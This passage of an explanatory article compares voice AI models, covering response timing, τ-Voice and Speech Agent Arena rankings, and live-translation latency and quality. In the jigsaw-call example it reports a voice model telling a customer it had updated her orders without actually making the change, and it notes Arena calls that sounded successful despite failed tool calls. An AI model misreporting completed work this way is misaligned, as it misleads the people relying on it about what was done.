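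These gaps are shorter than the time a person needs to prepare an answer. *Timing in Turn-Taking and Its Implications for Processing Models of Language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the time needed to plan even a short utterance at more than 0.6 seconds, and concludes that listeners predict how a turn will end and start to plan their reply while the other person is still talking. A voice system that waits for 0.8 seconds of silence before it replies has already waited four times the usual human gap. Gemini 4 Live's 0.39 seconds is close to the human range by itself, but the 1.19 seconds in the example is not.

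People often fill the gap when they are not ready to answer. Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using "Uh" and "Um" in Spontaneous Speaking*, found that English speakers tend to say "uh" before short delays and "um" before longer ones. They argued that speakers use these words to announce a delay, which can also let listeners know that the speaker wants to keep their turn. By this standard, an opener is useful if it lets the caller know the answer will take a moment. An opener before every reply, even when the answer was ready, would give the caller no information and make the call longer. The test questions were all puzzles, so the 95% figure fits either a model that uses openers only when it needs time or one that uses them before every reply.

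Experiments with machines suggest that fillers help mainly when the delay is long. In *How Quickly Should Communication Robots Respond?* (2008), Shiwa, Kanda, Imai and colleagues varied how long a talking robot took to respond. People preferred a delay of about one second, even to an immediate response. In a second experiment, the robot said "etto", a Japanese filler similar to "well", when its response was slower, and people minded the delay less.

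*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Katebi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for virtual-reality characters that ran on large language models. Delays of more than four seconds made the experience worse. Spoken and gestured fillers made the characters seem to respond faster, especially when the delay was long. Neither experiment involved telephone calls, where spoken fillers may matter more because people cannot see a face or a gesture.

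For Gemini 4 Live, this suggests that an opener is worthwhile before a three-second database search but may annoy users before an answer that would have been ready in one second. Developers can check this by timing the first useful word in answers to simple questions, with the opener and then with the model instructed to answer directly.

Some evidence also suggests that people prefer faster voice models. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) introduced a ranking based on blind live calls in which people choose between two voice models. The company found that people generally preferred models with a shorter time to first audio. But the models differed in many other ways, such as how natural they sounded, so this correlation does not show how much speed mattered.

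Comparing one model at two thinking levels removes many of those differences. On the later leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 1,092 points at minimal thinking and 1,063 at high. With a 29-point gap, people would be expected to choose the faster version only about 54% of the time. On the puzzles, the model took two seconds longer to start speaking at high, but the difference may have been smaller in the calls, since many were about simple matters such as a swimming pool's opening hours.

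## Rankings against rival voice models in simulated calls and blind votes

Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Live fifth on τ-Voice 2.0 but 19th in its Speech Agent Arena. In τ-Voice 2.0, the model handles simulated customer-service calls, and software checks whether it did what the customer wanted. In the Arena, people talk to two unnamed models and choose the call they preferred.

### How a simulated call works

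Sierra, which builds AI customer-service agents, developed τ-Voice with a researcher at Princeton University. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes 278 tasks set in a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Every task comes with a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a policy the tested model must follow. The shop's policy, for example, requires the model to confirm the caller's identity first and to get a clear "yes" before changing an order.

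A language model plays the customer. It has a script with the customer's problem, personal details and manner, and it improvises its lines during the call. A speech synthesizer reads the lines aloud in one of several accents. In the harder version of the test, software also adds street noise, car horns, coughs, gaps in the audio and remarks meant for someone else in the room. The two sides exchange audio every fifth of a second, so they can talk over each other. The customer sometimes interrupts or murmurs "mm-hmm".

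When the call ends, software compares the database with the correct final state. The model can look up records in any order, but it fails the task if it misses any required change. In some tasks, a language model also checks whether the tested model gave the customer the right information.

The simulated customer reads only a transcript of the tested model's speech, so a harsh or artificial voice doesn't lower the model's score. Tool results arrive instantly. Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that their customer is more patient than real callers and has a perfect memory. A slow, long-winded model can therefore do well as long as it finishes within the time limit.

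### A call about a jigsaw puzzle

The same paper includes the full record of a failed call from the shop, handled by a December 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio. The customer, Mei Patel, has ordered a 1,000-piece jigsaw that she now thinks is too hard for her child, and she wants the easiest one with the fewest pieces instead. She also thinks she mistyped her address and wants it corrected everywhere. She doesn't remember her email address, so the model has to identify her by name and zip code.

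To pass, the model must correct the address in her profile and on two pending orders, and swap the jigsaw in one of those orders. The shop's policy does not allow any more changes to an order once its items have been modified, so the model should correct the address on the jigsaw order before making the swap, although the customer asks for the swap first.

The first mistake came after 22 seconds, when the model searched for an email address the customer had never given. It then asked for her name and zip code and found her account about a minute into the call, despite the car horns. When she accepted its offer of a 500-piece puzzle, it fell silent for five seconds and never made the swap. She moved on to the address, and the model corrected the house number in her profile from 443 to 445.

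She then asked for the same correction on all her orders. The model told her that it had updated one of them, but it had not made the tool call. She thanked it and hung up after three minutes. The model failed the task because it had made only one of the four changes. A real customer might have wrongly expected at least one parcel to go to the correct address.

Two people examined 91 failed calls from the study to find the first serious error in each. The tested model made that error in 77 calls and the simulated customer in the other 14. Most of the models' errors were faulty reasoning (29 calls) or mishearing (26). Mishearing a name or an email address was especially damaging because the model could do nothing else until it had identified the customer.

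Voice models did poorly on τ-Voice at first. Google's model completed 26% of the noisy calls, compared with 35% for OpenAI's and 38% for xAI's. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the same tasks. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice score had reached 67% by April 2026. The largest single jump, 29 percentage points in about two months, came from an xAI voice model that could reason before it answered.

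### What version 2.0 changed

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself with Sierra's software. Its methodology page warns that scores from version 2.0 are not comparable with those from version 1.0, which it also ran. The main differences are these:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 airline, 114 retail, 114 telecom | 50 in each |
| Model that plays the customer | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5, with little reasoning |
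| Customer voices | Seven, five of them with accents or other distinctive speech | Two |
| Customer contradicts its script | No rerun rule listed | Artificial Analysis discards the call and runs it again, up to three times |

The rerun rule should remove some of the failures caused by the simulated customer. With two voices instead of seven, the test is probably less informative about callers with strong accents. In the original study, accents alone cut the xAI model's score on the shop tasks from 48% to 30%, but Google's only from 45% to 44%.

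Artificial Analysis has a separate test for mishearing, τ-Entity. The model calls a customer to collect one missing detail, such as a phone number or a medication, and has to get it right in three sound conditions. A clinic or a bank may learn more from this test than from an overall score for customer service.

### Gemini 4 Live's 79.6%

Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on τ-Voice 2.0 with its thinking level set to high, compared with 65.1% for Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, its predecessor for difficult tasks. The gain is 14.5 percentage points, or 22% relative to the old score, though some reports call it a 14% improvement. Failures fell by more than two-fifths, from 34.9% of calls to 20.4%.

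Version 2.0 has 150 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times, so the scores correspond to about 358 and 293 successful calls out of 450. If all 450 calls were independent, chance could move a score near 80% by about four points in either direction. The real margin is probably wider because the calls repeat the same tasks. The 14.5-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but a gap of one or two points between neighbours in the ranking could easily be.

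The improvement is also measured against Google's stronger September model, Extended Thinking, which scored 68.6% on version 1.0. The cheaper Gemini 3.8 Live scored only 30.1% on that version, so a company upgrading from it might see a much larger improvement on complicated requests.

Four models rank above Gemini 4 Live. The obvious candidates are the four that beat Extended Thinking on version 1.0:

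- Phonic 1.1, at 82.8%
- Phonic 1, at 79.9%
- GPT-Live-1 with Astra, at 74.5%
- Grok Voice 3.0, at 71.6%

These percentages come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. In late November the page already had a chart for version 2.0, but its main table still showed the τ-Voice scores published earlier that month, before the change. Those earlier scores are not comparable with Gemini 4 Live's 79.6%. GPT-Live-1 and Grok Voice 3.0 would both have needed higher scores on version 2.0 to stay ahead of Gemini 4 Live, so the actual top four may be different.

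Artificial Analysis also tests GPT-Live-1 under slightly different conditions. The model passes reasoning and tool calls to a second model, either Astra or Sol. Artificial Analysis gives it extra instructions for doing this and uses a different setting for the simulated customer, as Sierra recommends. Every other model gets only the standard instructions. A small lead for GPT-Live-1 over Gemini 4 Live might come partly from these differences.

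### Big Bench Audio and the Speech to Speech Index

Big Bench Audio, the set of 1,000 spoken puzzles that Artificial Analysis also uses for its timing test, no longer separates the best models well. Ming-3.0-audio-flash leads with 99.8%. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 97.7%, so Gemini 4 Live could improve on its predecessor by at most 2.3 percentage points. The puzzles don't test some of the skills that made the jigsaw call difficult, such as keeping track of several requests while the customer interrupts.

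The Speech to Speech Index gives equal weight to four results: Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, the Arena rating, and the share of Arena calls in which the model took the correct final action. Artificial Analysis has changed the formula twice since it introduced the Index in June 2026, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

*Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 82.6 when it came out in September, ahead of GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 81.5. By late November it was fifth, behind Phonic 1.1 (89.1), Phonic 1 (87.1), Grok Voice 3.0 (86.9) and GPT-Live-1 with Astra (83.2). Blake gave 82.6 as the score for both of Google's September models, but the cheaper one, Gemini 3.8 Live, scored only 74.5.

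A gain of 14.5 percentage points on τ-Voice adds 3.6 points to the Index if the other three results stay the same. A model can also score well on the Index despite a poor Arena result. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Live, Extended Thinking gained 9.6 Index points from its lead in simulated calls and lost only about two from its lower Arena rating. Developers who care mostly about how a call feels will need to check the Arena rating separately.

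### How the Arena turns votes into a ranking

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes a typical round. A paid participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient who wants a dental check-up on Tuesday at 9:30 or, if that time is taken, on the earliest free morning. The participant makes the same call to two models without knowing which they are, then must choose one, with no option for a tie.

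Fifteen of the Arena's 35 scenarios require tools, as the dental booking does. In the other 20, the model only has to answer from information it already has, such as the times and prices of beginners' yoga classes.

Artificial Analysis converts the choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. The method assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often people will choose each model:

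Expected share of votes for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Suppose A has 1,050 points and B has 950. The gap is 100, so the formula predicts that A will win 64% of the votes. If B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C directly. Artificial Analysis chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. Only the gaps are meaningful, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, at 1,000 points.

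A model's rating can change as new votes come in and new rivals join, even if the model stays the same. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), on the xAI website, listed Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking at 990 points in October, but by late November the model's rating was 960. Developers who want to compare two models should therefore use ratings from the same day.

### Nineteenth place

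Gemini 4 Live entered the Arena in 19th place, just behind Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, and the two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap. Each interval is the range of ratings that fit the votes reasonably well, and it narrows as the model receives more votes.

In September, most models on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* had 650 to 800 comparisons and intervals of about 27 to 30 points each way. Two models with fewer than 200 comparisons had intervals of about 40 points each way. Artificial Analysis publishes a rating only if the model has at least 100 appearances and an interval of no more than 75 points each way. A model that had just reached 100 appearances would probably have an interval of about 50 points each way.

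Suppose Extended Thinking has 960 points, plus or minus 30, and Gemini 4 Live has 950, plus or minus 50. Extended Thinking, the older model, leads by 10 points, which would give it 51% of the votes between the two. But the margin of error on that lead is about 58 points, so Extended Thinking's true share could be between 43% and 60%. There would be too few votes to tell which model people prefer.

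Despite the overlap, the two models may not be equally popular, and more votes might reveal a clear preference for either one. More votes could also move Gemini 4 Live up or down several places, since the middle of the ranking is crowded. In September, the ninth-place model could plausibly have ranked anywhere from sixth to 13th.

Gemini 4 Live's gap to the leader is much harder to explain by chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal thinking, which Google released in March, led the late-November table with 1,092 points. If Gemini 4 Live scores about 960 or below, people would choose the March model over it at least two-thirds of the time. Even at the top of the widest interval Artificial Analysis allows, Gemini 4 Live would score only about 1,035.

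### Google's models do worse in votes as they do better in simulated calls

The same contradiction appeared in results from late November, just before Gemini 4 Live came out. The τ-Voice scores in this table are from version 1.0. The last column gives the share of Arena tool tasks in which the model took the correct final action, such as booking the right appointment.

| Model and setting | Simulated calls | Arena rating | Correct final action |
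|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1, high | 82.8% | 1,053 | 92.9% |
| Phonic 1, high | 79.9% | 1,010 | 92.3% |
| GPT-Live-1, Astra, medium | 74.5% | 1,013 | 87.4% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 1,053 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 68.6% | 960 | 89.1% |
| GPT-Live-1, Sol, low | 59.3% | 1,022 | 90.9% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 47.6% | 1,000 | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 37.7% | 1,063 | 71.8% |
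| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 1,083 | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 26.2% | 1,092 | 74.6% |

Blind votes put Google's four entries, including Gemini 4 Live, in the opposite order from simulated calls. Extended Thinking came first of the four in the calls and last in the votes, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal thinking did the reverse.

Other companies' models do not follow this pattern. The full leaderboard has both scores for 21 entries, and the rank correlation between them is about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without Google's four entries, the correlation is about 0.7. Phonic 1.1 and Grok Voice 3.0 do well on both tests, so doing well on one doesn't require doing badly on the other. The explanation probably lies in something particular to Google's models.

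### Easier tasks and hidden failures

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in task difficulty. Gemini 3.8 Live took the correct final action in 93.2% of the Arena's tool tasks but completed only 30.1% of the simulated calls. Booking a check-up takes one final action, whereas the jigsaw call took four and had a trap in the policy. The Arena rarely tests whether a model can handle a complicated request, and more than half of its scenarios need no tools.

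Extended Thinking's rate of correct final actions was slightly lower than Gemini 3.8 Live's, at 89.1% against 93.2%. The intervals for these rates usually extend about four or five points each way, so the difference may be due to chance. But there is no sign that stronger reasoning helped with the Arena's tasks.

Voters also cannot always tell when a model has failed. When Artificial Analysis announced the Arena in August, it noted that some calls sounded successful although the necessary tool call had not worked. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal thinking led the votes at the time, despite getting about a quarter of its final actions wrong. Unlike a real patient, a participant who plays Joanne Mitchell will never arrive at the clinic to find that there is no appointment, which might have changed their rating of the call.

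A blind vote is therefore a poor way for a business to measure whether the work got done. It can still show which calls people would be willing to repeat, which τ-Voice cannot do because its simulated customer does not judge the voice.

### Thinking levels and speed

Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on τ-Voice with high thinking. Artificial Analysis usually lists each thinking level as a separate entry, with its τ-Voice score and Arena rating side by side. If it did so here, the 19th place in the Arena also comes from high thinking, and a difference in thinking level does not explain the two results.

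Past results suggest that the thinking setting has little effect on votes. Switching from minimal to high thinking lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's rating by 29 points and GPT-Realtime-2's by 17, and raised GPT-Realtime-2.1's by seven. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The same switch raised the models' scores in simulated calls by eight to 12 percentage points.

The time to the first sound does not explain the low rating either. Faster models generally do better in the Arena, but Gemini 4 Live starts speaking sooner than every model in the table above and still ranks 19th. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with high thinking takes about three seconds to start and had 1,063 points. Extended Thinking started 0.17 seconds later than Gemini 3.8 Live, which is far too little to account for a gap of 123 points.

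The time until the answer itself begins, after any opener, might matter more. Artificial Analysis does not publish this figure, so nobody can yet compare it with the votes.

### Voices and running commentary

Voice quality is a more promising explanation. When Artificial Analysis reviewed Arena calls in August, it found that popular models tended to sound more natural, produce fewer odd noises and respond quickly. Both Gemini 3.1 Flash Live entries were in the top three, although the model was weak at simulated calls and turn-taking, poor at puzzles with minimal thinking and slow to respond with high thinking. Its voice is one of the few remaining strengths that could explain those rankings.

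Another blind vote, *Voice Showdown*, also favoured an older Google voice model. Gosai, Gu and colleagues compared 11 models in users' own conversations, in more than 60 languages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio led their basic ranking of models that reply in speech. The same model completed few of the calls in the original τ-Voice study.

Google may have made the voice less appealing when it moved to models with stronger reasoning. This is conjecture, since no published test compares how Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live sound. In a fair test, listeners would choose between the two models reading the same sentences, so that the content and timing of replies could not affect the result.

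Another possibility is that callers dislike the openers and progress reports of Google's newer models, which would not bother the simulated customer in τ-Voice. Phonic and xAI may have avoided the problem with shorter replies, though there is no public evidence of this.

Artificial Analysis already asks Arena participants diagnostic questions after each pair of calls and keeps the answers separate from the vote. Those answers might show whether people objected to Gemini 4 Live's voice, its openers or something else. Developers can also test the openers on a small scale by instructing the model to skip them and asking a few dozen callers which version they prefer.

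## Translation tests: how fast and how accurate Gemini 4 Live Translate is

In Google DeepMind's own test, Gemini 4 Live Translate began speaking 1.83 seconds after the original speaker did, compared with 3.20 seconds for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Although it started sooner, on average it delivered each word later than the older model did. It also translated more accurately.

### Why an early start is risky

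Earlier translation systems were cascades, which often took 10 to 20 seconds, according to Google's *How AI made Meet's language translation possible*. A simultaneous translator must instead keep deciding whether to speak or wait to hear more.

A natural Hindi translation of "She returned the ring to the jeweller in Jaipur" is "Usne Jaipur ke jauhari ko anguthi lauta di", or word for word, "She Jaipur's jeweller to ring returned". The verb moves from second place to the end, and Jaipur moves from the end to near the beginning. The Hindi pronoun also depends on what follows. "She" is "usne" here, but it would be "vah" if she were going to return the ring tomorrow.

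A system that starts translating after "She returned the ring" can say "Usne anguthi lauta di", a complete Hindi sentence. It then has to add "to the jeweller" as an afterthought. If the speaker had said "the ring box", the system would already have named the wrong object.

The table compares this early start with waiting for the whole sentence. It assumes that both languages are spoken at three words per second and that computation takes no time.

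| | Starts after "ring" | Waits for the full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First Hindi word | 1.3 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| "Lauta di" ("returned") begins | 2.0 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Delay after the English "returned" | 1.3 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Hindi ends | 4.3 seconds | 5.7 seconds |

The early start is faster on every line, but the Hindi is clumsier and the risk of a mistake is higher.

### Published strategies

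The simplest strategy, wait-k, keeps the translation a fixed number of words behind the speaker. With k set to three, the system hears "She returned the" and says its first Hindi word, then says one more word for each new English word. But the second word of the natural Hindi sentence is "Jaipur", which the speaker has not yet mentioned. Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues point out in *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) that a small k forces the system to invent missing verbs, while a large k makes it unacceptably slow.

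Adaptive strategies vary how long the system waits before releasing a translation. In local agreement, the system retranslates the sentence as more sound arrives and commits only to the words that stay the same from one version to the next. Seamless, a translator from Meta, times its output using its attention mechanism, the part of the network that links each output word to the relevant input. *DIAL-S2ST* (2026) explains that a threshold controls when Seamless releases a word, so engineers can make it faster or more cautious without retraining it.

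Other models learn the timing together with the translation. Koshkin and colleagues at the Japanese company SB Intuitions built one called Hikari. Every 80 milliseconds, it produces either a piece of text or a "wait" token. To make the training data, the researchers matched each translated word to its English source word and placed it after the speaker had finished saying that source word. In one English-to-Japanese example, Hikari waited nearly two seconds through a long description of a man's clothes and then produced the Japanese in a burst.

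Hikari at first waited too often and fell behind, so the researchers trained it further on examples with artificial delays to teach it to catch up. This cut its English-to-German delay by 1.5 seconds and improved the translations. A translation model's slowness may therefore come partly from poor timing, which training can fix without reducing accuracy.

Google has not explained how Gemini 4 Live Translate decides when to speak. Like its predecessor, the model builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, whose documentation does not help because Gemini 3 Pro does not translate live speech. The best clue is an earlier Google Research system, described in *Real-time speech-to-speech translation*. To build its training data, engineers transcribed recordings, worked out when the speaker said each word, discarded clips where this failed, and machine-translated the rest. If Google used similar data for Gemini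 4 Live Translate, the model probably learned its timing from examples, as Hikari did.

### DeepMind's results

Google DeepMind tested both translation models through the Gemini Live API on 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) gives these results:

| | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
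| Initial wait | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds | 43% shorter |
| Word lag | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds | 20% longer |
| Translation quality (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 higher |

Initial wait is the time from the start of the original speech to the first translated sound. Word lag is the average time from the end of a spoken word to the start of its translated equivalent. The new initial wait is 1.83 seconds, which is 57% of the old 3.20 seconds. TrustList repeats Google's description of it as nearly half.

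With the new model, listeners hear a translated word about 4.8 seconds, on average, after the speaker finishes the original word. The older model's lag was 4.0 seconds, although it began translating 1.4 seconds later than the new one. The lag does not build up over a speech, so a word that ends at 8 seconds is heard at about 12.8 seconds, and one that ends at 20 seconds is heard at about 24.8.

The new model starts quickly but must then fall further behind the speaker. If its first sound translates an opening word that lasted 0.3 seconds, that word lags by about 1.5 seconds, and later words must lag by well over 4 seconds to produce an average of 4.81. By the same calculation, the older model's lag starts at 2.9 seconds and averages 4.00, a much smaller increase.

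Better grammar could explain some of this. In the Jaipur example, the lag on "returned" was three seconds longer in the natural Hindi sentence than in the clumsy one. GeekRadar reports that Google found better results for language pairs with very different word order, including English and Hindi. A model that reorders words properly would take longest to deliver some words in these pairs. If this explanation is right, a breakdown of word lag by language pair would show the largest increases for Hindi and Japanese.

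The new model might also leave less out. Word lag counts only words that have an equivalent in the translation, so a model can catch up with the speaker by skipping a phrase, and the skipped words don't count against it. Or the new model may begin with a safe word or two and then pause until it has heard enough to continue, in which case the shorter initial wait would help the listener little, much like an opener from Gemini 4 Live.

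### What the delay does to a conversation

When two people talk through the translator, both measures affect how long they wait. The person answering has to hear the end of the translated question, and the person who asked then waits for the translated answer to begin. These delays add up to 4.81 + 1.83 = 6.64 seconds with the new model, compared with 4.00 + 3.20 = 7.20 seconds with the older one. This assumes that the last word of the question lags by the average amount and that the other person answers at once.

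The asker therefore hears the start of a reply about half a second sooner. But if the important word comes in the middle of the reply, the total delay is twice the word lag, which is 9.6 seconds, up from 8.0. A quick "yes" will probably feel faster than before, and directions to the station will feel slower.

Google says Gemini 4 Live Translate is on the Pareto frontier for speed and translation quality. The new model is more accurate than the old one and has a shorter initial wait, but its word lag is longer, so it beats the old model outright only if speed is measured by initial wait. Word lag matters more for a conference app, because the audience waits for the start only once.

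### How the quality score works

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) identifies the scoring method as AutoMQM. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. In AutoMQM, a language model does this instead.

A common version of MQM gives one penalty point for a minor error and five for a major one. If a doctor says "Take two tablets after dinner" and the translation says "before dinner", that is a major error. An oddly formal word for "dinner" would be a minor error. A translation with both errors would get six penalty points.

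Google's model card does not give the scoring weights or the formula that turns penalties into a score between 0 and 1, so the 0.64 cannot be converted into errors per minute. As GeekRadar notes, it also does not mean that the model translated 64% of the words correctly. If the scale is linear, the rise from 0.54 to 0.64 closed a little over a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. That would be a clear improvement for one model generation, though many errors would remain.

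Automatic judges of this kind are fairly good at ranking translation systems. *LLMs as translation judges* describes a similar judge, GEMBA-MQM v2, which matched human judgements better on average than any other method in a 2024 benchmark. It needs no reference translation, so testers can use it on speech that nobody has translated. One live-translation test runs it ten times on each segment and discards the outliers, because a language model may score the same sentence differently from one run to the next.

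The judge can also miss problems with the sound. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Xue, Ouyang and Li, 2026) tested Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, a ByteDance translator that outputs both speech and text. Two speech recognizers each got more than 27% of the characters in its Japanese speech wrong compared with the text, which the researchers blamed on poor speech synthesis. A judge that read only the system's own text would have missed that listeners could barely understand the speech.

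### Voice and echo

Google DeepMind separately evaluates how the translation sounds. Its naturalness measure covers choppy audio, unintended noises and voice drift, a gradual change in the translated voice during a session. GeekRadar does not report Gemini 4 Live Translate's scores for naturalness or similarity to the speaker, or the results for rival systems in Google's comparison.

Researchers usually measure voice similarity with a speaker-recognition network, which turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the voice. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the original and translated speech, and a score of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. *DIAL-S2ST* uses this method and a second network that predicts how natural people would find the speech. Neither score depends on whether the translation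 is correct.

According to the June model card, the older model's voice could shift after a long pause or change gender, and the model could get stuck on one voice when several people spoke in quick succession. Google DeepMind's August edition of the card no longer mentions gender changes but keeps the other two warnings. In a meeting, a stuck voice could make it seem that the manager had agreed to something a colleague said.

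Starting quickly may make speech unnatural in another way, because the translator can run out of words it can translate reliably and stop mid-sentence. *NaturalFlow* (2026) treats these disruptive pauses as a separate problem. Neither initial wait nor word lag measures them directly.

Google also says the new model is better at ignoring its own echo. When a phone plays a Hindi translation aloud, its microphone picks up the Hindi. The model may treat this as new speech and translate it back into English, which the microphone then picks up too. Headphones prevent this loop, but two people sharing a phone across a table usually need the loudspeaker.

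Keeping the speaker's intonation and pitch may make echoes harder to reject, because the translated voice resembles a person in the room. Google has given no figure for the improvement that GeekRadar or TrustList reports. Anyone planning to use the loudspeaker can check echo rejection by playing a long translation in a quiet room and seeing whether the model responds to its own output.

### Independent tests of Google's previous model

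Independent comparisons so far cover Google's older translator, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Koshkin and colleagues tested it alongside OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Translate and their own Hikari on five collections of English speech, including conference talks. The table gives the average across the five collections.

| Direction and system | BLEU | COMET | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German: Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 37.7 | 0.85 | 2.7 |
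| German: GPT-Realtime-Translate | 36.8 | 0.89 | 4.3 |
| German: Hikari | 33.9 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| Japanese: Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 35.9 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Japanese: GPT-Realtime-Translate | 27.3 | 0.75 | 5.6 |
| Japanese: Hikari | 34.0 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| Russian: Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 35.8 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| Russian: GPT-Realtime-Translate | 31.3 | 0.81 | 4.8 |
| Russian: Hikari | 29.5 | 0.72 | 1.6 |

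Google's model was faster than OpenAI's in 14 of the 15 comparisons, usually by about two seconds or more. Which one translated better depends on the measure. Google's model scored higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons on BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference translation. OpenAI's scored higher in 14 of the 15 on COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings. COMET is better than BLEU at identifying good translations that are worded differently from the reference.

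COMET probably better reflects whether listeners get the right meaning, and by that measure OpenAI's model gained some accuracy by waiting longer. The researchers recommend human evaluation to settle such disagreements. They also tested a translator from the company Gradium on German and found it slower than Google's and less accurate on both measures.

The delays in this table are not comparable with DeepMind's 4.00-second word lag for the same Google model. Koshkin and colleagues used StreamLAAL, a measure for translation into text. It compares each word with an ideal schedule that spreads the translation evenly over the original sentence, whatever the order of meaning. Xue and colleagues define a similar schedule for translated speech:

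Ideal time of word i = start of sentence + (i − 1) × length of sentence / number of words

The schedule uses the word count of the translation or the reference, whichever is longer. If a sentence lasts six seconds and has 12 words in translation, the third word is due one second after the sentence starts. A system that finishes saying it at four seconds is three seconds late. Unlike DeepMind's word lag, this schedule does not penalize a Hindi verb for coming last. Using both measures would therefore help show whether Gemini 4 Live Translate's longer lag comes from better word order.

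A competitor's test produced less favourable results for Google. In *I benchmarked OpenAI's new GPT-Realtime-Translate against four other live translation systems*, Saleh, who works at VoiceFrom, compared five services, including VoiceFrom's, in eight language pairs. Google Meet was the fastest overall and by far the least accurate. VoiceFrom's system took a median of 7.3 seconds, compared with 5.4 for OpenAI's, and was more accurate than OpenAI's in six of the eight pairs. Saleh does not say which Google model Meet was using. A vendor's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but VoiceFrom has published its testing software so that others can repeat the work.

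Other research also finds that slower translators tend to be more accurate. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) found that its system's quality rose steadily as the researchers allowed more delay. In the German-to-English test by Xue and colleagues, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 had a delay of 5.9 seconds and scored 88.6 out of 100 for quality, while the French research model Hibiki-Zero had a delay of 3.3 seconds and scored 79.5. Gemini 4 Live Translate's longer word lag and higher quality score seem to fit this pattern, though its shorter initial wait is unusual.

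### Long speeches

Xue and colleagues also found that delays can build up during a talk. They played ten-minute English talks to two systems, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 and Meta's SeamlessStreaming. By the end of a talk, translations into Japanese were finishing more than 200 seconds late. The Japanese version of a sentence often lasted up to three seconds longer than the English, and the systems did not speed up enough to compensate. Chinese translations were shorter than the English, and Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 kept up with the talks.

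A test on short segments would miss this problem, because a system that loses one second per sentence is only a few seconds behind after three sentences. DeepMind's 4.81 seconds is therefore not a reliable estimate of the delay at the end of an hour-long lecture. A conference organizer could play the model a recorded talk of the right length and time how long the translation continues after the speaker stops.

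### Comparison with human interpreters

Interpreting researchers commonly put the average delay between speaker and interpreter, called the ear-voice span, at two to four seconds, though it varies widely between languages and speakers. Gemini 4 Live Translate's word lag of 4.81 seconds is somewhat longer, and Gemini 3.5's 4.00 seconds was at the upper end of that range. The comparison is rough because studies of interpreters differ in how they mark the start and end of the delay.

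Human interpreters often predict what a speaker is about to say, and they prepare by reading the speaker's slides or paper in advance. They also condense, which lets them catch up when a speaker is repetitive. Preparation seems to help machines too. *SimPOTrans* (2026) compared research systems with delays of two seconds or less, and the only one that beat SimPOTrans's own English-to-German score was a cascade that used extra context from PDF documents. Gemini 4 Live Translate accepts only audio, so it cannot read a speaker's slides or paper.

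Good evidence on whether machines match professional interpreters is scarce, and Google's products are often missing from it. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, left Google Meet out of a study of English-Chinese interpreting because its speech translation was still a restricted beta. Ding also cites a 2025 evaluation by the World Health Organization's interpreters, who judged the Chinese output of Wordly, another product sold for meetings, to be well below an acceptable standard. That result does not apply to Google's model.

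### Twelve pairs and more than 70 languages

DeepMind tested 12 language pairs, which can include at most 24 languages, so the test left out at least 46 of the 70 or more that Google supports. The three pairs that GeekRadar names are English to Hindi, English to Japanese and German to English. If the other nine also include English, the test covered no more than 13 languages. Twelve pairs is 0.6% of the 2,000 that Google advertised for its headphone translation test in 2025.

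The test is still good evidence that the new model translates better than the old one for the kinds of pairs it included. With 1,500 segments, chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.10 in the average. But some pairs could have got worse even though the average rose. If the segments were evenly divided, each pair had 125, which is enough to detect a large change in one pair but not a small one.

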